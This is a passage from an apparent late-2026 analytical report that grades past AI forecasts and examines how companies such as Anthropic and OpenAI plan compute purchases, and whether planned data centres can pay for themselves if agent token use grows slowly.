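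He published in October 2026, before several of the forecasts were due at the end of that year, and this timing favours his conclusion that the forecasts were too low. A year-end forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the real figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies is still unresolved, and he thinks it may prove too high. The timing doesn't explain the maths and programming results, where the errors were enormous.

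People who already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

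The forecasters were much less accurate on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of this error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

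The result for AI-assisted work makes one current forecast look easier to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect the share to be 18% in 2030. That would require growth of about 35% a year if the share was 4% at the end of 2025, but only 26% a year if it was 5.7%.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project has twice graded its AI 2027 scenario by estimating how fast real events have moved compared with those in the scenario. At a pace of 50%, a change that takes one month in the scenario takes two in reality. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

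That number depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important for tracking AI progress. Those seven are the most relevant to hardware demand, though, and most were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at a run rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on a programming benchmark and estimates of how much AI speeds up software research were behind the predictions.

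In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. Events may have sped up, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest to come true.

The new grade delays the start of the scenario's most dramatic year by only 7 to 11 months. The scenario put that start in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. At 75%, they become 28, which moves it to August 2027.

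Actual revenue has since risen well above the scenario's projection. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's run rate that month was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

Evidence on capability from November 2026 is mixed. Zvi thinks the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But Naam finds that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

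### The "year of the agent"

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output (VentureBeat, *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence*, 2025). His colleague Kevin Weil said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotels. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

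The computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this happened. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, who said the industry had been overpredicting and that "Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate name.

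Newport's verdict is fair for most office work but too harsh for programming, where agents did join the workforce. He accepts that coding agents were already good, and they spread quickly in 2025. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to the AI Futures Project. Still, there is little sign that agents materially changed companies' output, since nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or jobs.

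*AI 2027* made a more accurate forecast than Altman did. It predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use while coding agents began to change programming.

Altman may have been wrong mainly about the date. Agents began using more tokens than people on OpenRouter in February 2026, and always-on agents from three large companies became available that autumn. An error of a year or so matters little to someone following the technology, but it matters more to someone planning hardware, because some data centres take about that long to build.

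### Barclays and 14 times the chips

In late 2024, Barclays analysts O'Malley, Sandler and Young (2024) made one of the boldest forecasts of hardware demand from agents. They expected demand for AI chips to be 250% above Wall Street's forecasts in 2025 and to reach 14 times its then-current level by 2027. They called 2025 and 2026 the "Agent Era".

By the bank's own figures, agents taking on more tasks could explain only a small part of the forecast 14-fold rise. O'Malley and colleagues estimated that giving agents 2% of business tasks in 2025 would raise the computing needed for inference by 15%. They expected agents to do 7.5–10% of tasks by 2027. If computing rises in proportion, that adds 56–75% to the 2025 requirement. Most of the forecast growth therefore had to come from other sources, such as consumer chatbots, training, or agents using much more computing per task.

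Whether the 14-fold forecast is coming true depends on the unit of measurement. Nvidia's sales give a rough check in dollars. According to Epoch AI, its revenue from AI computing chips and systems was $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025 and $111 billion in the following three quarters. The later figure is equivalent to about $148 billion a year, 1.45 times the previous year's revenue. To grow 14-fold in three years, sales would have to multiply by 2.4 each year, so they were well behind after the first. They would now have to more than triple in each of the next two years to catch up, reaching $1.4 trillion in 2027.

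Nvidia doesn't seem to expect that. In 2026 it projected over $1 trillion in shipments and orders through 2027, according to *Barclays reiterates Overweight rating on Nvidia stock at $275 target*. Even if the full amount fell in 2027, it would be too little, though later orders could add to it.

The forecast looks too low when measured in computing power. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity grows 14-fold in about two years and three months, so it would reach the Barclays figure in early 2027. After three years it would be 36 times the starting level. The two results differ mainly because a dollar buys more computing every year.

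Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the AI chips sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If that was the total at the start of 2026, it would have to grow about 2.7 times to reach Dean's projection of 40 million by the end of the year. That growth is at the low end of the recent range.

The forecast for 2025 was a poor prediction of sales. Nvidia's $148 billion would have been 250% above Wall Street's expectations only if analysts had expected $42 billion, less than half of the previous year's revenue. Barclays could reply that it was forecasting how many chips the world would need, and that sales fall short of need during a shortage.

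Barclays also predicted that inference would take more than 70% of AI computing by 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Barclays' "AI Roadmap"* (2024). Gartner's figures for AI-optimised cloud infrastructure imply about 55%, although they measure spending rather than computing.

Barclays has since changed its method. In a 2026 Barclays podcast, Tom O'Malley said the earlier approach of estimating demand from assumptions about models and chip utilisation "was messy". He now starts with what AI companies such as OpenAI expect to spend and works out how much their cloud suppliers must invest. By that method, AI capital expenditure would peak at about $1 trillion in 2028. The 2024 forecast had put 2028 spending on chips for consumer inference alone at more than $1.1 trillion.

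The new method avoids guessing how many tokens agents will use, but it relies on AI companies' plans. Brad Rogoff, Barclays' head of research, objected on the podcast that these companies have an incentive to make big promises. O'Malley, however, said that Wall Street had underestimated AI investment since late 2022. His figures implied that other analysts expected roughly $700 billion for 2028. By autumn, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than that in 2026, although their totals include ordinary cloud servers.

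### When traffic doubled every hundred days

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. This belief came largely from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998).

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, checked it against the network data they could find. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year. That was still very fast growth, but the difference compounds:

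| Years | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days | Traffic if it doubles every year | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 12.6 | 2 | 6 times |
| 2 | 158 | 4 | 39 times |
| 3 | 1,980 | 8 | About 250 times |

The industry built far more capacity than it could use, although no company built 250 times what it needed. Better optical equipment added to the surplus by letting each fibre carry more data. Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, even though internet traffic kept growing throughout.

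The hundred-day figure had been accurate in 1995 and 1996, when the web took off and traffic doubled every three or four months. Growth slowed to about a doubling a year by 1997, but people kept quoting the old rate. They could do so partly because the private networks that replaced the US government's public internet backbone in 1995 published little data.

Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with token counts from 2026. Agents' token use on OpenRouter rose 14-fold over six months, doubling about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would grow more than a million-fold in three years.

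Matsuoka's estimates suggest a smaller error for the market as a whole. If underlying demand grows two- to threefold a year and published counts grow four- to sevenfold, a planner who relied on the counts would overestimate demand by a factor of 2.4 to 43 after three years. An error at the low end would be painful but possibly manageable, since growing demand would fill the extra capacity within about a year, while one at the high end would be much more like the fibre glut.

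### Capability, revenue and hardware

Scorecards of past forecasts give opposite results because they cover different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by September, one had come true, and Altman's claim about agents was among the four misses. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Prominent predictions tend to be extreme, and a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

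Five cases are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. One success in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Todd's evidence covers more forecasts, but they are far from independent because they all concern the same 18 months. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, most of them would have been too high.

Forecasting questions tend to cover things that are easy to measure. A benchmark yields a score on a known date, but nobody publishes a count of the tasks that agents complete unattended. Epoch AI points out that even a benchmark built to track AI research uses unusually tidy tasks with quick feedback, so accurate forecasts of its scores are little help in predicting when AI will automate research.

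Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that the transformed economy they also predicted hasn't appeared yet. Todd agrees that large effects on growth and employment haven't arrived, but says most forecasters didn't expect them by now.

Revenue falls between capability and these wider effects, and it is the best evidence so far that people will pay for AI. It grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, which makes a repeat of the fibre bust less likely in the near term. But demand for chips may not grow as fast as revenue, because the computing needed per dollar of revenue can fall.

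Rising investment is weaker evidence of demand than rising revenue is. Companies have repeatedly built more than Wall Street analysts expected, but they build before most of the agents exist. A 1998 forecast of heavy spending on fibre would also have been right for two years, even though the traffic forecast behind that spending was already wrong.

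## What happens to a company that buys computing for the wrong year?

A company that buys computing for a boom in demand may go bankrupt if the boom comes late. If it comes early, the company loses sales or has to rent extra chips at a high price. The boom came early for Anthropic in 2026. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he would not buy for the fastest growth he could imagine, and less than three months later the company was renting a whole data centre from SpaceX. By November it had promised to spend about $900 billion on future computing, so a late boom has become the bigger danger.

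### Amodei's case for caution

In his interview with Patel on 13 February 2026, Amodei said he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" within one or two years, but was much less sure when customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one year later, or two, or five at the very latest. Anthropic has to order computing a year or two ahead, before it knows when that revenue will arrive.

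He gave an example based on Anthropic's own growth:

1. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to about $10 billion at the start of 2026.
2. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.
3. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order computing worth $1 trillion a year in advance. Over five years, that is a $5 trillion commitment.
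4. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt, and no hedge could save it.

Amodei added that a one-year delay, or fivefold growth instead of tenfold, would also ruin the company. The table shows the company's estimated shortfall in each case before its revenue caught up with its $1 trillion bill, assuming that growth continues and every dollar of revenue goes towards computing.

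| What goes wrong | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Time to reach $1 trillion | Total shortfall by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue is 20% too low, then grows fivefold a year | $800 billion | 2 months | About $14 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year from the start of 2026 | $250 billion | 10 months | About $400 billion |
| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | 12 months | About $610 billion |

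The $800 billion case is much less dangerous than Amodei suggested, unless growth stops there and leaves a gap of $200 billion every year. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion in one funding round, enough to cover the first shortfall twice. The other two cases would probably be fatal. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record and raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*.

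Amodei's example is also extreme because $1 trillion of computing produces only $1 trillion of revenue, leaving no profit. Later in the interview he described a healthier business that spends $100 billion a year on computing, using half to earn $150 billion from customers and half to train new models. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue needs only $667 billion of computing, and it would still be $133 billion ahead if revenue came to $800 billion. With fivefold growth, it would start out about $417 billion a year behind. Amodei was therefore right that a year's error could ruin Anthropic, but a 20% revenue shortfall probably wouldn't.

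### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution contradicted Amodei's forecasts. He argued that someone who expects a country of geniuses within three years should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 at the latest, since the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages. He also thought slow customers wouldn't matter much, because if banks and drug companies were reluctant to use the AI, it could start its own companies or work on improving AI.

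Amodei replied that nobody could produce $10 trillion of computing by mid-2027. Based on his estimate of construction, he expected the whole industry to be spending trillions a year by 2028 or 2029 anyway. He also questioned whether $1 trillion of computing a year would be much more useful than $300 billion. Patel said it would be if a competitor had bought $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt before seeing it if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

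Patel concluded that Amodei was acting as if trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to see how that revenue would not arrive before 2030.

Patel and Amodei disagree mainly about whether very capable AI can earn money before other companies reorganise around it. Patel's argument is strongest for research, because an AI company can put its own models to work without persuading anyone to buy them. But that research doesn't bring in money to pay this year's data centre bill. Amodei's caution is more consistent with his forecasts than Patel allowed. He put the chance of such AI within one to three years at about 50%, and a company can believe that and still avoid a purchase that would bankrupt it if the AI took longer.

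### How much should a company buy?

Shops have the same problem with anything they must order before they know how much they will sell. The standard solution is called the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. The seller considers one more copy, which costs the same whatever happens but earns money only if a customer turns up for it. For computing, the rule is to keep adding capacity until

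chance that demand exceeds capacity = cost per unit ÷ revenue per unit

In Amodei's healthier business, $50 billion of computing serves customers who pay $150 billion, so each $1 of computing supports $3 of revenue. The company should therefore stop adding capacity when the chance of needing more falls to one in three.

Suppose next year's customers want either $20 billion or $50 billion worth of AI. Serving them takes $6.7 billion of computing in the low case and $16.7 billion in the high case. The table shows what is left after paying for the computing.

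| Purchase | Demand is $20 billion | Demand is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for $20 billion of revenue | $13.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Computing for $50 billion of revenue | $3.3 billion | $33.3 billion |

Buying for the high case costs an extra $10 billion and brings in an extra $30 billion if demand is high, so it is profitable on average when the chance of high demand is above one third. At 40%, the company should buy enough computing to support $50 billion in revenue, even though $20 billion is more likely. With margins this good, a planner who buys for the most likely year can buy too little.

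Thin margins make it riskier to buy early. If $1 of computing supports only $1.25 of revenue, buying early pays off on average only if the chance of high demand exceeds 80%. At that margin, a company that spends $40 billion on computing to support $50 billion of revenue, but brings in only $20 billion, loses $20 billion instead of making a small profit.

The risk of bankruptcy raises the threshold further. Suppose the $20 billion loss would bankrupt the company and destroy $100 billion in future profits. With the thin margin, buying for the high case earns $6 billion more than buying for the low case if demand is high, and $124 billion less if demand is low. The chance of high demand now has to exceed 95% for the larger purchase to be worthwhile. In Amodei's trillion-dollar example, $1 of computing brings in only $1, so the purchase can't make a profit even if high demand is certain.

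Training has the opposite effect, because chips that customers don't need can still improve the next model. If $1 of idle computing is worth 50 cents as research, the threshold in the original example falls from 33% to 20%. But Amodei pointed out that each additional dollar of research is worth less than the one before, so the 50 cents would shrink as the surplus grew. Training also brings in no cash until customers pay for the new model, so it helps a company with plenty of money much more than one close to bankruptcy.

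It's hard to say which margin applies to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and the cost of serving paying customers at $2.38 billion. That is $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent, and a threshold of 15%. But all of Anthropic's computing cost $8.95 billion, which gives $1.82 of revenue per dollar and a threshold of 55%. The lower threshold is correct only if Anthropic can serve more customers without doing more research. Amodei doubts a company can do this for long, because customers leave once its models fall behind.

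### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 were far too low. In October 2025, it expected annualised revenue of $20 billion in its main case and $26 billion in its best case, according to a Reuters report summarised by Inc. Russia. The following month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump* reported that the company forecast revenue of up to $70 billion for 2028. By 31 October 2026, its run rate was already $81 billion.

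Most of the unexpected growth came early in the year. In May, the investor GIC published a funding statement that put the run rate above $47 billion, nearly five times its level at the start of January. At that pace, it would have grown about 80-fold over a full year. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic had bought enough computing for quite optimistic cases, but not for tenfold growth.

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between late 2024 and mid-2025 it ordered the computers it used in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion. It couldn't correct the mistake in those orders with a new order on the usual schedule, which would arrive in 2027 or later.

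SpaceX had capacity available immediately. It had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and in May it leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. The companies enlarged the deal several times. By October Anthropic expected to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

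A company that can rent computing later should buy less in advance. If renting is impossible, each missing dollar of computing loses $3 of revenue, so buying early pays if the chance of needing the capacity exceeds one third. If the company can rent for $1.50 what would have cost $1 in advance, a shortage loses it only the extra 50 cents, and buying early pays only if that chance exceeds two thirds. Anthropic's caution looks more sensible when renting is possible, even though its forecasts were so wrong.

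But Anthropic was lucky that SpaceX had a large data centre, Colossus 1, that it evidently didn't need for its own models. One company's surplus can't make up for another's shortage if they all make the same mistake. If agents arrive later than every company expected, those with too many chips will struggle to find tenants.

Anthropic could also have eased the shortage for customers by moving more chips to them, but this would have slowed its research. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale describes customer demand as consistently greater than the available computing, but doesn't explain how the company divides that computing between customers and research.

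### The third quarter

Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it, because they choose how much computing to buy before they know what demand will be. Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 fits this well. Revenue rose 144% from the previous quarter while the company was still using mostly computing it had ordered earlier, and it made its first operating profit, $974 million. It had told investors to expect profits starting in 2028.

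In the third quarter, revenue grew much more slowly, by 47% to $16.96 billion, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The loss fits the theory less well, since it came partly from having bought too little computing. The revised prospectus, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

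Anthropic's total spending on computing rose 77% to $9.86 billion, and its computing cost per dollar of revenue rose from 48 to 58 cents. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid for short-term capacity. If it paid long-term prices for everything it used in the second quarter, a premium of about 50% would explain the whole increase. The premium may be higher, because the company says its efficiency also improved. However, Anthropic had already rented some SpaceX capacity at reduced introductory fees. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that the end of those discounts explains the higher costs.

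Why growth slowed matters more for future orders. Zvi blames a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive, along with a possible summer lull, and expected growth to pick up after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearly saturated.

Revenue didn't seem to be levelling off in October, when the run rate rose by $10 billion, or about 14%. At another $10 billion a month, it would end the year at about $100 billion, the tenfold growth that Amodei had decided not to buy for. But growth of 14% a month, or 47% a quarter, is slightly less than fivefold a year. If that pace continues through 2027, revenue will be roughly $500 billion a year at the end of it, half of what Amodei's imaginary company needed to pay its bill. He was therefore too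 cautious about 2026, but his decision not to order $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027 still looks wise.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic responded to the shortage by committing to far more computing. In September, a confidential draft of its prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned spending, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or take-or-pay (owed regardless of use), according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

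The increase is partly a matter of definition. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the published totals combine minimums, maximums and different sets of contracts. The largest contracts with stated amounts were these:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
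| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for broken terms or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for broken terms or missed targets |
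| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda can't lease a site in time |

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less than the minimum. In the 2 November version of the prospectus, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total either came with a right to cancel or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. About 76% had neither, close to the 80% in September.

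Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company is offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June, it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

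A slow year wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic soon. It expected to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months to September 2027. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the November share sale, which raised another $107.3 billion. Together, these could cover that year's payments more than three times over without any revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that revenue over those 12 months would be $193.6 billion if quarterly growth stayed at 47%, and $81.7 billion if growth continued to slow. The lower figure is barely above the run rate in October, so growth would have to almost stop for revenue to be that low.

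The computing bills become riskier later in the decade. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year. At the third quarter's ratio of computing costs to revenue, Anthropic would need about $180 billion in annual revenue, a little more than twice its October run rate of $81 billion. It would get there by spring 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, it wouldn't cover even the computing bills.

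Anthropic is less cautious than it was when its commitments are measured against revenue. At the end of 2025, its minimum purchase commitments were about $55 billion, roughly six times its annualised revenue. The November total is 11 times the October run rate, although it includes leases, which the earlier figure leaves out. Lenders have taken on some of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt tied to Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it arranged before revenue jumped.

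### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI initially planned to spend much more. In November 2025, an investor asked Sam Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit $1.4 trillion through 2030. In response, Altman offered to find a buyer for the investor's shares, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. The plan averaged $280 billion a year over five years, more than 20 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

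By February 2026, OpenAI had cut the amount it told investors it would spend on computing by 2030 to about $600 billion. *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (Tangermann) quotes an analyst who said the market wanted revenue to grow fast enough to justify the spending. Soon after the cut, demand boomed and left Anthropic short of computing. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported that the projection had risen by a quarter. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month that put the figure at $856 billion and lowered the amount of cash OpenAI expected to burn to $278 billion.

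OpenAI therefore reversed about a third of its cut within five months. These revisions suggest that much of the original $1.4 trillion was never binding, since a company with mostly take-or-pay contracts could not have easily removed $800 billion from its plans. The figures may also cover different kinds of spending. Either way, announced plans are a poor guide to what a company must pay, and a supplier that builds a factory based on them takes a serious risk.

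OpenAI's partners can also limit how much it buys. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia reduced a proposed financial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. A company that is sure when the boom will come may still be unable to buy for it if its lenders and suppliers are less sure.

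### Paying to decide later

An exit clause lets a company use capacity now and decide later whether it needs it for the long term. Suppose a five-year contract with no exit costs $1 a year, while a flexible one costs $1.50 for the first year. After that year, the company will know whether demand will last, and can either leave or sign up for the other four years at $1 each. The fixed contract costs $5 in total. The flexible one costs, on average, $1.50 plus $4 times the chance that demand lasts. That is less than $5 unless the chance is at least 87.5%, so paying 50% more in the first year can be worthwhile.

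The calculation depends on ordinary capacity being available at the end of the first year. During a shortage it might not be, and the company would have to keep paying the higher price or lose its customers.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX works roughly like the flexible contract. It consists of two agreements, which neither side can cancel until January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so the agreements could end between early April and the end of June. If Anthropic left at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

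SpaceX has the same right to leave, which makes the clause less valuable to Anthropic. If agents spread quickly in 2027 and chips become even scarcer, SpaceX could take the capacity back for its own models when Anthropic needed it most, or threaten to do so unless Anthropic pays more. According to Infobae, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated in November, stating that the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk responded that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen.

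Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic also secures data centre space early but delays committing to accelerators until it has a clearer idea of how many it needs. This leaves the more expensive decision until last, since computing hardware makes up most of the cost in McKinsey's middle scenario. The approach works only if chipmakers can deliver quickly once Anthropic orders, which was far from certain in late 2026.

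Anthropic intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. But nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional or cancellable capacity is due after September 2027, several months after the SpaceX agreements could end. Some of the suppliers still have to raise the money to build it. If they can't, Anthropic may have to keep renting from SpaceX for longer than it would like.

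Anthropic can give notice at any time once the fixed periods are over, so it doesn't have to decide in January. Each month it waits will cost up to $3.1 billion in rent but give it another month of evidence about demand. That includes demand for Claude Duet, its always-on agent, which will have been available for less than six months when the second fixed period ends.

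## Can the planned data centres pay for themselves if agent use grows more slowly?

The planned data centres can pay for themselves if token use roughly doubles every year until 2029, according to a model Matsuoka published in July 2026. If token use grows by only 50% a year, more than half of the capacity will be idle by 2029. Falling prices encourage people to use more tokens, but probably not enough to fill the data centres without a lot of new work from agents. If that work comes late, AI companies and small cloud providers will probably lose money first, but lenders and electricity customers could lose money too.

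### How much growth the plans require

Matsuoka compares the growth of capacity with the growth of demand, and measures both by how much data the chips fetch from memory. From announced spending, he assumes that capacity will grow 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, which multiplies it by 2.6. Demand rises with the number of tokens but falls as each token needs less data. He doesn't print a formula for utilisation, but this one reproduces his results:

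utilisation in 2029 = (g × (1 − e))³ ÷ 2.6

Here g is the yearly growth in tokens and e is the yearly fall in data per token. The formula assumes that the data centres are exactly full in 2026.

His central value for e is 30%. The savings come from compressing agents' stored contexts, sending easy jobs to smaller models, and designing models that use only some of their weights for each token. With e at 30% and token use growing 1.5-fold a year, hardware demand grows only 5% a year, and 45% of capacity is in use in 2029. The table shows other combinations. Figures above 100% mean a shortage.

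| Yearly growth in tokens | Data per token falls 15% a year | Falls 30% a year | Falls 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 80% | 45% | 22% |
| 2-fold | 189% | 106% | 51% |
| 2.2-fold (Goldman Sachs) | 256% | 143% | 69% |
| 3-fold | 638% | 356% | 173% |

Matsuoka puts the threshold for solvency at 90% utilisation. Reaching it requires token use to grow 1.6-fold a year if the data per token falls by 15%, 1.9-fold if it falls by 30%, and 2.4-fold if it falls by 45%. Goldman's forecast of 24 times the tokens in four years could therefore produce either a shortage of 43% or a surplus of nearly a third, depending on how fast the data per token falls. Matsuoka has reason to expect slower savings, because the compression of stored contexts is already close to its theoretical limit. But companies that trim what their agents re-read could push the savings towards 45%.

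The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of a delay. If token use grows only 1.4-fold in 2027 and then follows Goldman's forecast, with e at 30%, utilisation drops to 68% in 2027 and recovers to 89% in 2029, and capacity is short again in 2030. If the slow growth lasts two years, utilisation falls to 47% in 2028 and is still only 76% in 2030. A second slow year does far more damage than the first because companies keep adding capacity during it. Two slow years also take up half of the four years over which Matsuoka assumes owners write off a chip.

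His own downside case is worse than a delay because growth never recovers. Token growth slows from threefold in 2026 to 1.1-fold in 2030, when less than 60% of capacity is in use.

### Weak points in the model

The assumption that capacity and demand match in 2026 is too pessimistic, because companies were short of computing capacity for much of the year. If customers wanted 50% more than the data centres could supply, token use would need to grow about 1.7-fold a year, rather than 1.9-fold, to reach 90% utilisation.

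A more important problem is that the capacity figure may be too low. Epoch AI projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year, or 12-fold in three years. Token use would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to fill that capacity. The 3.2-fold figure overstates the problem, because chips' arithmetic speed tends to improve faster than their memory speed and some of the computing will go to training. But 45% capacity growth in 2027 looks modest for an industry that plans to spend more than $1 trillion.

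Matsuoka accepts that companies would cancel projects in a bad year. If token use grew 1.5-fold a year and companies halved the capacity they planned to add in 2028 and 2029, utilisation in 2029 would be 58% instead of 45%. If they added nothing after 2027, it would be 80%. Companies had shown little sign of cutting back by mid-November 2026, and Amazon and Meta had kept their spending plans for the year, according to Energy News Beat's *The AI Boom Didn't Run Out of Demand* (2026).

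Voters may slow construction anyway. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) report in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. They argue that this opposition could save AI companies from building too many. But it is a crude way to prevent overbuilding, because voters choose by location and have no reason to block the data centres that would be hardest to fill.

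Matsuoka also gives probabilities for five scenarios:

- **Landlords (25%).** Demand stays near the solvency line, and companies with older, paid-off chips set prices and rent to everyone else.
- **Crash (25%).** Token growth falls below 1.7-fold a year, or the prices of the best models collapse along with those of cheap ones.
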